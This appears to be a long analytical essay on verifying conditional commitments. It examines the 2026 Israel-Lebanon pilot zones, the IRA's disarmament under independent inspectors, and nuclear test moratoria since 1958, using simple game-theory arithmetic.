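Violence and disputes surrounded the handover. The Washington Institute's *Israel and Lebanon's Hesitant Steps on the Long Road to Peace*, an August analysis by Assaf Orion, a former head of strategic planning in the Israeli army, lists a Hezbollah attack on 18 July that caused casualties in the Lebanese army, a shooting on the day of the handover, and an Israeli strike that killed a Lebanese soldier on 7 August. The Lebanese army also found a Hezbollah weapons cache, which Orion takes as a sign that the model can produce results. On 26 July the Lebanese army accused Israel of stopping its soldiers from taking over villages as agreed (Just Security's *The Israel-Lebanon Framework Agreement* (2026)). Strategiecs' *Pilot Zones in Southern Lebanon* (2026) reports that Israel told Washington in late August that the pilot had failed, and sent troops back towards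 Zawtar al-Gharbiyeh on 30 August. It is the only source for both claims.

Eurasia Review reports that by mid-November nobody had certified any of the zones as free of armed groups. Ynet's *Hezbollah is back*, an Israeli news report from more than 100 days after the handover, says the group is returning. Its main evidence is that a health service and a charity linked to Hezbollah are working openly in Zawtar al-Gharbiyeh, in one video beside Lebanese soldiers helping to recover bodies. Israeli officials also say that the Lebanese army avoids searching private homes. If true, that would matter more, because unsearched homes might hold rockets, while the presence of a health service is no evidence of them.

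The dispute is partly about wording. The framework calls for the dismantling of armed groups and their "associated infrastructure". Israeli officials can count a charity that houses displaced families as part of Hezbollah's infrastructure, and Lebanese officials can disagree. The two governments have not appointed a neutral verifier who could rule on this.

### Three reasons to go second

Israel's case for staying in southern Lebanon rests on the safety of its northern towns, some of which lie within sight of Lebanese villages. After Israel left southern Lebanon in 2000, Hezbollah moved up to the border. A Security Council resolution required the group to stay north of the Litani after the 2006 war, but it stayed in the south and opened fire again in October 2023. If Israel leaves first, the towns' safety depends on the Lebanese army, which Katz does not expect to "suddenly become lions charging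 at Hezbollah". Just Security's *Washington Is Backing the Wrong Lebanon Strategy* argues that occupation and buffer zones have failed to bring stability before. Israel held a strip of southern Lebanon from 1985 to 2000, and Hezbollah grew strong by fighting it there.

CSIS's *Beyond the Rome Talks* reports that the Lebanese government wants a timetable, faster handovers inside the occupied area and an efficient way to verify them. The government argues that its army cannot establish authority in places it may not enter, or win over people whose homes Israel has demolished. Israeli operations also give Hezbollah its main justification for keeping its weapons. Orion, who largely supports Israel's position, agrees that a smaller Israeli presence would strengthen Beirut politically. But Israel had no troops in the southern villages for most of the years between 2000 and 2023, and even then the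 Lebanese state did not take control there. It feared a civil war, and still does, because Hezbollah is better armed than the army and some soldiers sympathise with the group.

Hezbollah's leader, Naim Qassem, said that tying the withdrawal to disarmament "crosses all red lines", and that the deal gave Israeli troops legitimacy and could lead to annexation. In Hezbollah's view, giving up its weapons while Israel holds the land would reward Israel for taking it and leave the Shiites of the south with nothing to bargain with. Hezbollah claims that its weapons drove Israel out in 2000, when Israel left without any agreement. Its recent record gives less support to the claim that its weapons can force Israel out, since Israel held a few positions near the border before the attack of 2 March 2026 and a zone several kilometres deep afterwards.

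### The circle

A small calculation shows how these positions block each other even if everyone is sincere. Suppose that a full exchange, withdrawal for disarmament, would leave each side 3 better off than it is now, and that a side that performs and gets nothing back loses 4. Let q be the probability, in the eyes of the side going first, that the other will reciprocate. Going first is then worth

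3q − 4(1 − q),

which is positive only if q is above 4/7, or about 0.57. Waiting is worth 0. If each side puts q at 0.3, both wait. The side that goes second runs no risk, because it can see what the other has done, so each can truthfully promise to perform as soon as the other has.

Small stages lower the trust needed to start. If the sides divide the exchange into ten equal steps, the one that goes first risks only 0.4. If the other reciprocates, the remaining steps can follow and bring the full 3. Starting is now worth 3q − 0.4(1 − q), which is positive once q is above about 0.12. This assumes that a partner who reciprocates the first step will reciprocate the rest. Slantchev's example of land for security gives a reason to doubt that, since the temptation to stop grows towards the end.

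Pilot zones are steps of this kind, but they have taught each side little about the other. A step raises q only if a partner acting in bad faith would be reluctant to take it. An Israeli government that intended to stay for good would still hand over villages where it had no troops, and a Lebanese army that never meant to confront Hezbollah would still enter a village and leave its houses unsearched. Beirut has proposed Bint Jbeil and Khiam, two towns in the border area, as the next zones, and an Israeli government that meant to stay would be reluctant to withdraw from them. Orion wants to start with a search of Hezbollah's strongholds around Nabatieh, which an army unwilling to confront Hezbollah would be reluctant to carry out. Israel prefers to extend the Lebanese army's control where there are no Israeli forces. Lebanon24 (2026) describes a plan for a second pilot north of the Israeli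 line, in an area of about 160 villages that Israel does not hold.

Israel must also recognise a step once it is complete. Let r be the chance that Israel accepts a cleared zone as cleared. Lebanon gains from going first only if q times r is above 0.12, so if q is 0.3, r has to be at least about 0.4. If Israel judges alone and accepts only one cleared zone in five, the product is 0.06 and Lebanon should not start. A neutral judge who recognised nine cleared zones in ten would raise the product to 0.27. Small stages therefore depend on a judge. Israel, which occupies the land, now acts as one by withholding its consent to the next zone.

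This calculation treats Lebanon as a single player, which makes the agreement look better than it is. The Lebanese government would gain from a withdrawal, but Hezbollah holds the weapons and refused the deal. The Doha agreement also depended on a group that had not signed, al-Qaeda, but the Taliban were stronger than al-Qaeda and could have expelled it. The Lebanese army may not be able to disarm Hezbollah, and if it can't, Hezbollah can keep Israel in Lebanon by doing nothing. The group might prefer that to losing its weapons, since the occupation helps to justify them. Michael Young of the Carnegie Middle East Center, quoted in the Los Angeles Times, thinks that Israel pushed for the deal "knowing it wouldn't work", because it can accept failure as well as success. If he is right, the government in Beirut and the roughly one million displaced people have the most to lose from an unmet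 condition, and neither controls the weapons or the troops.

### What Sinai can lend to Lebanon

Orion recommends a smaller version of the Sinai observer force, with the United States, Israel and Lebanon at its core and perhaps a private company doing the checking. In early December, Haaretz reported that Israel wants private security firms in this role instead of an international force, partly because it fears that participating countries would use the mission to influence events (Yeni Şafak's *Israel wants private firms to monitor south Lebanon, Haaretz says* (2026)). A Western diplomat quoted by TRT Haber doubted the proposal's authority, funding and effectiveness. TRT Haber also noted that Egypt and Israel had already made peace when observers arrived in Sinai.

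The MFO is an even weaker precedent because it took up its duties on the day Israel completed its withdrawal, so it never had to decide whether Israel should leave. It counts soldiers and tanks in open desert and checks them against agreed numbers. A monitor in southern Lebanon would have to look for weapons hidden in homes, a problem that inspectors also met when the Irish Republican Army disarmed. It would also have to tell Israel that it no longer had grounds to stay. The arbitrators at Taba did tell Israel this, but their decision was about a boundary pillar, not weapons that could be rebuilt or smuggled back in.

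Israel and Lebanon could follow the example of Taba by replacing the general condition with a narrower question. Israel might list the sites it suspects in a zone, and the Lebanese army might have thirty days to search each of them in front of a monitor. This would follow Schelling's advice to tie terms to overt acts, since a monitor can confirm that the army searched a house but nobody can prove that a village contains no Hezbollah supporters willing to fight. It would also help to count a zone as cleared unless the monitor objected within a set time. Delay would then favor withdrawal, whereas under the present annex it leaves Israeli troops where they are. Israel would probably resist such a rule because an error would endanger its towns, so it would have to be free to return if fighters did, as it was in practice in Sinai.

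All of this requires a monitor that both sides accept. Washington doesn't want to use American troops, and Israel opposes a new UN mission and any security role for France or Turkey. Prime Minister Nawaf Salam insists that any force needs the Security Council's approval. Myerson's ideal judge is independent of the promiser but not hostile to it. The Lebanese would see a firm that Israel chose and paid as under Israel's control, and Israel thinks that France is hostile. The existing UN force, which has patrolled the south since 1978, loses its mandate on 31 December 2026 and has a year to leave. France is trying to preserve some of the force's monitoring during that year.

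The three governments expect to resume talks about monitoring within weeks. Israel may have a new government by then, since Gadi Eisenkot, a former army chief, was close to forming one at the start of December (Shehadeh and Succar 2026, *Beyond military deployment*).

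## Disarmament of the IRA, 1998 to 2005: missed deadlines and independent inspectors

The Belfast (Good Friday) Agreement of April 1998 had the same gap as the Lebanese framework, because the group with the weapons did not sign it. The Agreement aimed to end a thirty-year conflict in Northern Ireland between republicans, who want a united Ireland, and unionists, who want to stay in the United Kingdom. It also aimed to disarm every paramilitary group within two years. Only the Irish Republican Army (IRA) knew where its weapons were. Its allied party, Sinn Féin, took part in the Agreement but promised only to use its influence to bring about disarmament. The IRA missed every date that others set. It first destroyed weapons in October 2001 and finished in September 2005.

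### A promise to use influence

Voters approved the Agreement on 22 May 1998, which made 22 May 2000 the target date for disarmament. In the text reproduced in the British-Irish Council's *Agreement reached in the Multi-Party negotiations*, the parties confirm that they intend "to use any influence they may have" to achieve disarmament by then, "in the context of the implementation of the overall settlement". An undated draft in the Quill Project's archive was firmer, committing the parties to work to achieve disarmament, with the armed groups starting as soon as the agreement took effect.

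It was almost impossible to catch a party breaking the final version of the disarmament promise, because a breach meant having influence over an armed group and failing to use it, and outsiders could observe neither. The British and Irish governments had set up an Independent International Commission on Decommissioning (IICD) in 1997, under John de Chastelain, a retired Canadian general. In July 1999 the IICD (1999) reported that all the parties claimed to be complying and that it had "no basis for challenging these assertions". The IRA had not yet named anyone to talk to the commission. When British ministers accused it of betrayal in February 2000, the IRA (2000) replied that it had "never entered into any agreement" on disarmament.

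Unionists thought the distinction between Sinn Féin and the IRA was a pretence. David Trimble, who led the Ulster Unionist Party, said republicans had to choose between the two. Sinn Féin's leaders answered that they could not make the IRA give up its weapons. The agreement's vague wording let them sign without ordering the IRA to disarm, which many republicans regarded as surrender. Hauswedell and Brown, in *Burying the Hatchet*, a study for a German research centre on disarmament, quote a senior republican who thought the leaders had to choose between their political careers and a possible split.

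A penalty could still reach the IRA through Sinn Féin, which wanted ministries in a power-sharing government. In the first section's repeated game, a promiser whose breach is certain to be detected gains 10 and loses 18. Suppose the IRA gains the 10 by keeping its weapons, but Sinn Féin loses the 18. The IRA then disarms only if the weight it gives Sinn Féin's losses is more than about 0.56 times the weight it gives its own gains. If Sinn Féin grows and has twice as much to lose, the threshold falls to about 0.28.

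### Three dates

Trimble's Ulster Unionist Party at first refused to govern with Sinn Féin until the IRA began to disarm, a policy known as "no guns, no government". In November 1999 he persuaded the party to enter government before the IRA had begun. He showed his colleagues post-dated resignation letters from himself and the party's other ministers, to be used if the IRA had destroyed no weapons by the end of January, and 58 per cent of the party's delegates agreed. The new government took office on 2 December.

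On 31 January the IICD (2000) reported that the IRA had not told it when disarmament would start. It added that disarmament was "a voluntary act", so a schedule would be useful only if those with the arms agreed to follow it. Peter Mandelson, the British minister for Northern Ireland, suspended the government on 11 February, before Trimble could resign. That same day, according to the IICD (2000), the IRA's representative described the context in which it would put its arms beyond use, the phrase it preferred to "decommissioning". The Irish prime minister, Bertie Ahern, called this highly significant (Oireachtas (2000)), but Mandelson, who alone decided on the suspension, thought it too unclear to keep unionists in government. The IRA withdrew its offer and broke off contact with the commission. An IRA spokesman told the republican newspaper An Phoblacht that the British had "binned" the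 commission's report.

Three months later both sides tried again. The British and Irish Governments' *Statement by the Two Governments* (2000) moved the target for full implementation to June 2001. In it, Britain offered to restore the institutions by 22 May and to reduce its security measures if it judged that the threat had fallen. The next day the IRA (2000) promised to begin putting its arms beyond use "completely and verifiably" in the context of full implementation by the governments. Each side would therefore judge whether the other had met its condition, but the IRA also offered to let outsiders inspect some of its dumps within weeks. The government returned on 30 May, according to the Peace Accords Matrix's *Northern Ireland Good Friday Agreement*. The IRA had not given up any weapons by the Agreement's own deadline, eight days earlier.

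The inspectors were Martti Ahtisaari, a former president of Finland, and Cyril Ramaphosa, who had helped negotiate the end of apartheid in South Africa. In June the IRA opened three dumps to them, South Africa's Mail & Guardian reported. Ahtisaari and Ramaphosa (2000) stated in *Report on the First Inspection of IRA Weapons Dumps* that they had made sure nobody could use the contents without their detecting it. Hauswedell and Brown call this a "two-key" system. The inspectors found the dumps untouched in October (Ahtisaari and Ramaphosa, 2000) and again the following May (Ahtisaari and Ramaphosa, 2001).

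Inspection made it riskier for the IRA to use those weapons, and it got republicans used to showing arms to outsiders. It did not reduce the arsenal, and the inspectors did not report how much of it the three dumps held. Trimble told The Irish Times that inspected dumps were "not the permanent solution" and asked for a timetable.

The second official target date passed in June 2001. The IICD (2001) admitted that it had met neither date and concluded that it could not influence the armed groups "by making demands or by setting deadlines". Loyalist groups, the paramilitaries on the unionist side, were waiting for the IRA to start or to declare its war over. Trimble resigned as first minister on 1 July. On 6 August the commission announced that the IRA had proposed a method that met its requirements (The Irish Times' *Decommissioning statement*). Unionists wanted weapons destroyed, and the IRA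 withdrew the proposal within days. London twice suspended the government for a day, each time giving the parties six more weeks to elect a first minister. The remaining Ulster Unionist ministers resigned on 18 October. Five days later the commission reported that it had watched the IRA put a quantity of arms, ammunition and explosives beyond use (text in The Irish Times). Trimble was back in office by early November.

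The commission underrated deadlines. In response to Trimble's deadline of January 2000, the IRA made its first conditional offer, which was lost when the government was suspended. As the May 2000 deadline approached, it made a stronger promise and allowed the inspections. After missing the June 2001 target, it agreed to a method and then carried out the first disposal. It made concessions each time because the government that gave Sinn Féin its ministries was about to fall or had already fallen. But it had accepted none of these dates, and it offered about as much as was needed to bring the government back.

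Missed deadlines did not end the process, mainly because a British minister could suspend Northern Ireland's government and restore it by order. The NATO states that withheld ratification from Russia had no penalty they could adjust in this way. Suspension also had a drawback, which Trimble pointed out in 1999 when he complained that it would "punish the good and guilty alike". He wanted to expel Sinn Féin instead, which would have required the support of the SDLP, the moderate nationalist party. The British and Irish governments could also overlook breaches. In the summer of 1999 the IRA killed a suspected informer and was caught smuggling guns from the United States, and neither government treated this as the end of the IRA's ceasefire.

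One later deadline did have direct force. Until February 2010, an amnesty protected paramilitaries from prosecution over weapons they handed in, and anyone still holding weapons after it ended risked prison. The Ulster Defence Association, the largest loyalist group, disarmed in January 2010, and the commission announced disposals by two small republican groups on 8 February, according to CAIN's *Reports and Statements by the Independent International Commission on Decommissioning (IICD)*.

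### The long suspension

The IRA destroyed a second batch of weapons in April 2002. That October, police raided Sinn Féin's offices in the parliament building while investigating an alleged IRA spy ring. Unionists threatened to leave the government, and Britain suspended it. The suspension lasted more than four years.

In October 2003 the IRA disposed of weapons for a third time, as part of a plan to restore the government. De Chastelain had agreed to keep the details secret and could tell reporters only that the weapons included "light", "medium" and "heavy" ordnance. Trimble halted the plan because he needed figures to show his voters. The next month the Democratic Unionist Party (DUP), which had opposed the Agreement, overtook his party in elections, and Sinn Féin overtook the SDLP.

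The DUP and Sinn Féin came close to a deal in December 2004. The IRA said it had agreed to finish disarming, if possible by the end of that month, with two clergymen watching. The DUP also demanded photographs. Its leader, Ian Paisley, had said the IRA should wear sackcloth and ashes, and the IRA rejected the demand for photographs as humiliating. Within two weeks robbers stole £26.5 million from the Northern Bank in Belfast, and the police and both governments blamed the IRA, which denied it. In January 2005 IRA members killed a Catholic man, Robert McCartney, after a row in a Belfast bar. His sisters' campaign for justice took them to the White House.

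The IRA (2005) announced in September that its disarmament was complete. In the same statement, it said that on 28 July it had ordered an end to its armed campaign and authorised its representative to complete the disarmament.

### What the commission saw

De Chastelain and his Finnish colleague, Brigadier Tauno Nieminen, handled every weapon themselves, working from six in the morning until late at night. They identified, counted and weighed the material, which included surface-to-air missiles, flamethrowers and heavy machine guns. The law forbade them to record serial numbers. These details come from the *Transcript of Press Conference given by the Independent International Commission on Decommissioning* (2005).

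The commissioners could testify directly that the weapons they had seen were gone, but they had to infer that the IRA had kept none. *Decommissioning of IRA Weapons* (Nieminen, de Chastelain and Sens, 2005) reported that the commission's inventory was consistent with estimates from the British and Irish security forces. But the estimates were ranges. If the security forces had estimated between 1,000 and 1,500 rifles and the IRA had owned 1,400, it could have handed in 1,100, kept 300 and still matched the estimate.

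De Chastelain had other reasons for believing the IRA. Much of the ammunition arrived loose and in many calibres, which suggested that members had emptied small caches around the country. He had also heard indirectly from the security forces that they were doing so. If a hidden stock were found later, it would undermine what he believed the republicans were trying to achieve. He conceded that he had "no way of knowing for certain" and that someone might find a forgotten dump. In January 2006 the commission examined claims that the IRA had kept some weapons and stood by its finding. A British government assessment in 2015 judged that the IRA still had access to some weapons, although its leadership was committed to politics.

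The two clergymen were Father Alec Reid, a Catholic priest who had long acted as a go-between in the peace process, and Harold Good, a former president of the Methodist Church in Ireland. They could describe the disposal to people who saw no reason to trust three foreigners. They declared that the IRA had disarmed "beyond any shadow of doubt" (RTÉ (2005)). They confirmed that the disposal had taken place, but they knew no more than the commissioners about what might remain elsewhere. Paisley argued that they could not be independent because the IRA had approved them.

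### Secrecy and surrender

Unionists objected that the public had to rely on a secret count of an arsenal whose size was also secret. Without photographs or figures, a voter could not tell a large disposal from a token one. A reporter suggested to de Chastelain that the IRA was telling its own members it had destroyed only dummy weapons. He denied that the weapons were dummies, but secrecy made it easier for the IRA to give its members a different account.

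The commission replied that there would have been no disposals without confidentiality. Some IRA members did not accept that they had lost, and would give up weapons only if nobody could present the act as a defeat. As Myerson would expect, photographs would have increased the audience cost that the IRA's leaders faced for keeping their word. By contrast, the Loyalist Volunteer Force, a small splinter group, invited the media when it handed over nine guns in December 1998. Hauswedell and Brown think it mainly wanted early release for its prisoners.

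De Chastelain said in 2005 that the governments would receive the inventories once all the groups had finished, but they never received them. According to Paterson's *Written Ministerial Statement Final Report of the Independent International Commission on Decommissioning*, the commission argued in its final report that publishing the details could encourage attacks on groups that had taken risks for peace, and it sent its records to the US State Department.

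### Why the IRA finished

The threat of suspending the government helps to explain the IRA's first disposal of weapons, but not its last. By July 2005 the government had already been suspended for almost three years, and nobody had promised to restore it in return for the weapons. Inspection explains little about the timing, although the trust that de Chastelain built with the IRA's representative over six years made a quick finish possible.

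Hauswedell and Brown argue that the attacks of 11 September 2001 led republicans to make a decisive start on disarmament, because the attacks changed the international climate for armed groups. The arrest in Colombia that August of three IRA suspects accused of helping the FARC guerrillas had already embarrassed Sinn Féin in the United States (Peace Accords Matrix's *Disarmament*). But the IRA had proposed its method of disarming five weeks before the attacks, so they can explain only its decision to go ahead. The resignation of the unionist ministers in October is at least as likely a cause of that decision.

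Sinn Féin's growth probably mattered more over the whole period. In June 2001 it became the largest nationalist party, and Hauswedell and Brown describe the weapons as ballast that republicans could now throw overboard. The arsenal also had less military value than its size suggests. De Chastelain pointed out that most recent IRA activity had relied on home-made explosives, which anyone could mix from fertiliser and sugar. In the inequality, g had fallen and v had risen. Because the IRA could still make explosives, disarmament did less to prevent a return to violence than unionists had hoped, and its main value was as evidence of the IRA's intentions.

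The events of 2004 and 2005 best explain why the IRA stopped asking for something in return for disarming. In December 2004 it was ready to give up all its weapons as part of a deal. Seven months later it did so without one, after the robbery and the killing had turned both governments and many American supporters against it. This reading rests on timing and public statements, because the IRA has not opened its records. The DUP waited until May 2007 to share power with Sinn Féin, after Sinn Féin had also agreed to support the police.

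## Pauses in nuclear testing since 1958

A state that pauses nuclear testing keeps its bombs, laboratories and usually its test sites, and promises only not to set off a nuclear explosion. Nuclear powers have paused three times when no treaty in force required them to. The Soviet Union ended the first pause in 1961 with its largest series of tests up to then. It observed the second pause alone for a year and a half, then resumed testing in 1987. The third began in the early 1990s, and only India, Pakistan and North Korea have announced nuclear explosions since July 1996.

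| | 1958–1961 | 1985–1987 | Since the early 1990s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stopped | The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, within days of each other | The Soviet Union alone | The Soviet Union in 1991, the United States in 1992, France and China in 1996 |
| Stated condition | Each government set its own | The United States should stop too | In American law, no foreign tests after September 1996 |
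| Judge of the condition | Each government for itself | The Soviet Union | Each government for itself |
| How it ended | Soviet tests from 1 September 1961 | An American test, then a Soviet one, in February 1987 | Still in place in October 2026 |

### Three declarations, 1958 to 1961

At the end of March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a series of tests, announced that it would stop testing and called on the United States and Britain to do the same. According to the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, this put the US government under great political pressure. But both Western powers went on testing, and the Soviet Union started again in September.

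In the summer of 1958, scientists from the Eastern and Western blocs met in Geneva and concluded that governments could detect tests and supervise a ban. On 22 August, in *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, Eisenhower (1958) offered to withhold American tests for a year from the start of negotiations, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. He would then extend the halt a year at a time, provided that an agreed inspection system was working and arms control was making progress. He did not specify in the statement who would decide whether these conditions were met.

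The United States and Britain stopped testing on 31 October, when the talks opened, although the Americans had not finished their test series. The Soviet Union tested twice more in early November. Eisenhower (1958), in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, said this released the United States from its offer to stop, but that it would not test "for the time being". The Soviet Union then stopped too. The three governments had signed no agreement, and no inspector had the right to enter any of their test sites.

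In August 1959 the three governments renewed their halts on different terms. The United States extended its halt to the end of December. Britain said it would not test while the Geneva talks were useful, and the Soviet Union said it would not resume testing unless the Western powers did. On 29 December Eisenhower (1959), in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, let the American promise lapse. He said the United States considered itself free to resume testing, and promised only to announce any test series in advance. The United States then went another twenty months without testing, though it had not promised to.

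France had never joined the pause. It exploded its first bomb in the Algerian desert in February 1960 and had conducted four tests by the end of April 1961. The Soviet government complained that a NATO member was testing on the West's behalf. Its own promise to pause depended on "the Western powers" also refraining from tests, and it alone could decide whether that phrase included France.

The United States also decided in secret what its own pause allowed. In 1959 designers at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, found that four types of bomb already in service might produce a nuclear explosion if an accident set off their conventional explosive. According to *Hydronuclear Experiments* (Thorn and Westervelt, 1987), the laboratory checked by detonating bomb assemblies underground with too little uranium or plutonium for a normal nuclear explosion, and raising the amount in small steps.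 The laboratory had been told that the president approved and that such an experiment was "not a nuclear weapon test". It conducted 35, and the most powerful released as much nuclear energy as four-tenths of a pound of high explosive. That is a defensible reading of a promise not to test weapons, but the other two governments had no chance to dispute it.

### Preparing during the pause

The Soviet Union used the pause to prepare for much larger explosions. *A Review of Nuclear Testing by the Soviet Union at Novaya Zemlya* (Khalturin, Rautian and colleagues, 2005) draws on Russian books and memoirs published after the Cold War. It reports that between November 1958 and August 1961 the Soviet military built a testing area on Novaya Zemlya, an Arctic archipelago, for bombs of around 100 megatons (equal to 100 million tons of TNT). In 1960 the military also began digging tunnels there for underground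 tests, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit.

The physicist Andrei Sakharov, who helped to design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, learnt of the decision to resume testing when the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced it at a Kremlin meeting. Sakharov was the only person there to object openly, according to the American Institute of Physics's history *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*. Time's *Sakharov*, an extract from his memoirs, dates the meeting to 10 July 1961. Sixteen days later Khrushchev discussed testing and disarmament with an American envoy (Wilson Center Digital Archive, *Record of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy*, 1961). American negotiators were still making new proposals in Geneva in the last week of August, according to the White House (1961).

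Moscow announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume testing, and it exploded the first bomb on 1 September. American listening stations detected it the same day. The Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference website, lists no Soviet tests in 1959 or 1960, 59 in 1961 and 79 in 1962. In the autumn of 1961 the Soviet Union exploded 24 bombs in the air over Novaya Zemlya, with a combined force of 86 megatons. One of them, on 30 October, yielded 58 megatons according to the scientists involved, or 50 according to official publications, and remains the largest explosion anyone has set off. The tests of 1961 and 1962 account for about 77 per cent of the explosive force of all Soviet tests.

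A power can gain by preparing in secret and then breaking a pause first if its rival is unprepared. Suppose each needs eight months to prepare a series of tests in the atmosphere, and each month of testing alone is worth 2 units. If the power starts preparing only when it announces the end of the pause, its rival can start preparing the same day, and neither gets a lead. If it has already prepared in secret, it tests alone for eight months and gains 16 units, or 11 after subtracting 5 for the effort of preparing. But if the rival is also prepared and can follow within a month, the lead is worth only 2 units, and the power has a net loss of 3.

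The real interval was close to eight months. The United States fired an underground test on 15 September 1961 but did not test in the atmosphere until late April 1962. President Kennedy explained the delay in his address *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (White House, 1962) and vowed never again to offer an "uninspected moratorium". He argued that a free society could not keep leading scientists working on an experiment that might never take place, or keep large laboratories on standby in case another nation broke an agreement. Kennedy was defending his own decision to test in the atmosphere, but Thorn and Westervelt report that Los Alamos also had trouble keeping its scientists, with many of its testing experts moving to other work less than a year into the pause.

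Detecting the tests therefore did not help, because the time to respond had passed before the first explosion. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, thought a signed treaty would have the same defect. The minutes in *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament* record his worry that the Soviet Union could observe a ban for several years while preparing its next series of tests.

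Khrushchev had motives besides the military lead. An American intelligence estimate of 7 September 1961, in the State Department's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961), listed pressure from Soviet commanders, who wanted tests for missile defence, and the wish to frighten the West during the Berlin crisis. According to the estimate, Soviet leaders had expected in the spring that the United States would resume first. Such an expectation can end a pause by itself. In the first section's repeated game, a promiser certain of detection would gain 10 from a breach and lose 18. If it thought there was a 30 per cent chance in each period that the other side would resume anyway, the loss would fall to about 3.4, less than the gain.

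Kennedy still wanted a ban on all tests, with inspectors who could visit the site of a suspicious tremor. The United States wanted at least seven inspections a year, and the Soviet Union offered two or three. In August 1963 the two countries and Britain instead banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could detect from outside each other's territory. They continued to test underground.

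### Alone, 1985 to 1987

The Soviet Union stopped testing on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. Its new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, promised not to test until the end of the year, and for longer if the United States joined. The Reagan administration refused because it wanted tests to check old weapons and develop new ones. It dismissed the offer as propaganda, and some officials suspected that Moscow had first hurried through the tests it needed. The Nuclear Weapon Archive lists 10 Soviet tests in 1985, all before the halt, and 27 in 1984, which gives that suspicion little support.

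Gorbachev extended the Soviet halt four times. In January 1986 he extended it to the end of March, and later until the next American test. When that test came in April, the Soviet government said it was free to resume testing but did not. In May, after the Chernobyl accident, he extended the halt to August, and in August to the end of the year. By December Soviet newspapers had counted 24 American tests since the halt began. The United States tested again on 3 February 1987, and the Soviet Union resumed testing on 26 February.

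Gorbachev had stopped Soviet tests before the United States did anything in return, so the Americans gained nothing extra by joining. Each extension also showed them that refusing would not end the Soviet halt at once. He had more effect on American politics. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to cut off money for all but the smallest tests, though it dropped the measure before Reagan met Gorbachev in Reykjavik that October.

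### Seismometers at Semipalatinsk

The halt also let American scientists put instruments near a Soviet test site. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations around the main test site in each country, according to NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986). By mid-July the Americans had installed about a dozen seismic devices in the hills near Semipalatinsk, Kazakhstan, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986). NZPA-Reuter's *Soviets to monitor U.S. nuclear tests on site* reported that Soviet scientists were due to bring equipment to Nevada by November.

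Seismologists can usually tell an explosion from an earthquake by their seismic waves. An explosion pushes rock outward in all directions, which produces strong compression waves and weak surface waves. In an earthquake, two masses of rock slide past each other and produce stronger surface waves. The difference is harder to see in small events because the surface waves fade into background noise before they reach distant instruments. Stations near a test site pick up signals that distant ones miss.

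The project showed that Moscow would accept foreign instruments next to its most secret sites, which Khrushchev had refused to do. In September 1987 the two teams set off three large chemical explosions near Semipalatinsk to measure how sensitive the stations were. The records also improved American estimates of the size of Soviet tests. But three stations around one site could not rule out tests elsewhere. On 1 August 1986, while the Soviet Union claimed to be observing its halt, the ground shook near Novaya Zemlya, an area with few earthquakes. According to Smith, in *Geosciences*, regional data were not enough to determine the cause, but records from distant stations later showed that it was an earthquake.

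Van der Vink and Paine, who reviewed the test negotiations of 1982 to 1990, argue that opponents of a ban misrepresented uncertainties in American monitoring and treated them as a fatal flaw in seismic verification. Monitoring could not rule out every small explosion, but this did not mean that a state could hide a useful series of tests.

### A pause outlasts its law

Gorbachev declared another halt in October 1991, and Russia kept to it after the Soviet Union collapsed. In 1992 the United States Congress passed a law that stopped American tests for nine months, allowed up to fifteen more for limited purposes, and prohibited them after September 1996 unless another state tested. President Clinton extended the halt and conducted none of the fifteen tests. The last American test took place in September 1992. The American halt also ended British testing, which relied on the Nevada site. France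 stopped in 1992, conducted six more tests in 1995 and 1996 despite worldwide protests, and then closed its test site. China tested until July 1996.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions, opened for signature in September 1996. It can enter into force only once 44 named states have ratified it, and nine of those ratifications are missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified; India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed; and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The American Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. By its terms, the 1992 law stopped prohibiting American tests when India tested in May 1998. The United States has not tested since, although no statute forbids it.

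The treaty's preparatory organisation in Vienna has nevertheless built most of a monitoring network of 321 stations and 16 laboratories. The stations use seismometers to record shocks in the ground, underwater microphones and low-frequency detectors to pick up sound in the oceans and the air, and samplers to check the air for radioactive particles and gases. The organisation estimates that the network can detect an explosion of about 500 tons of TNT anywhere in the world, and smaller ones in many regions. The first tests of the Soviet Union, Britain, China and India were between 15,000 and 20,000 tons, according to the NSF (1996), the American government's science foundation. It added that many other seismic stations could also record a secret test. The unfinished network detected North Korea's first test, in 2006, which had a force of less than 1,000 tons.

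A state can weaken the seismic signal of a nuclear test by exploding the bomb in a large underground cavity, a method called decoupling. The air in the cavity absorbs part of the shock, so less of it reaches the rock. Larger bombs need much larger cavities, and the state must also dispose of the excavated rock unseen and prevent radioactive gas from leaking. The American National Academy of Sciences concluded in 2002 that no state could be confident of hiding an explosion of more than one or two thousand tons this way.

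### Why nobody has broken it

The United States has conducted 1,032 tests, the Soviet Union 715, France 210, and Britain and China 45 each, according to the Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945*. The Americans check their weapons with computer simulations and experiments based on data from those tests. They would learn relatively little from a new test, whereas China, with far fewer tests, could learn much more if everyone resumed. In the inequality, the American gain from a breach is small and the loss large. China would gain more, but a breach would invite a new series of American tests, and China would be blamed for ending a pause that almost every government supports.

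Tests that a state could hide also tend to be less useful. The most powerful Los Alamos experiment released less than a millionth of the energy that today's network can detect anywhere in the world, but Thorn and Westervelt judge that such experiments could contribute almost nothing to designing new weapons of the modern type. A test big enough to prove a new warhead would probably be detected within minutes. Uranium enrichment produces no such signal, so inspectors have to enter the plant. But a nuclear explosion of a few hundred tons in a cavity might be both useful and hard to detect, and suspicion now centres on explosions of this size.

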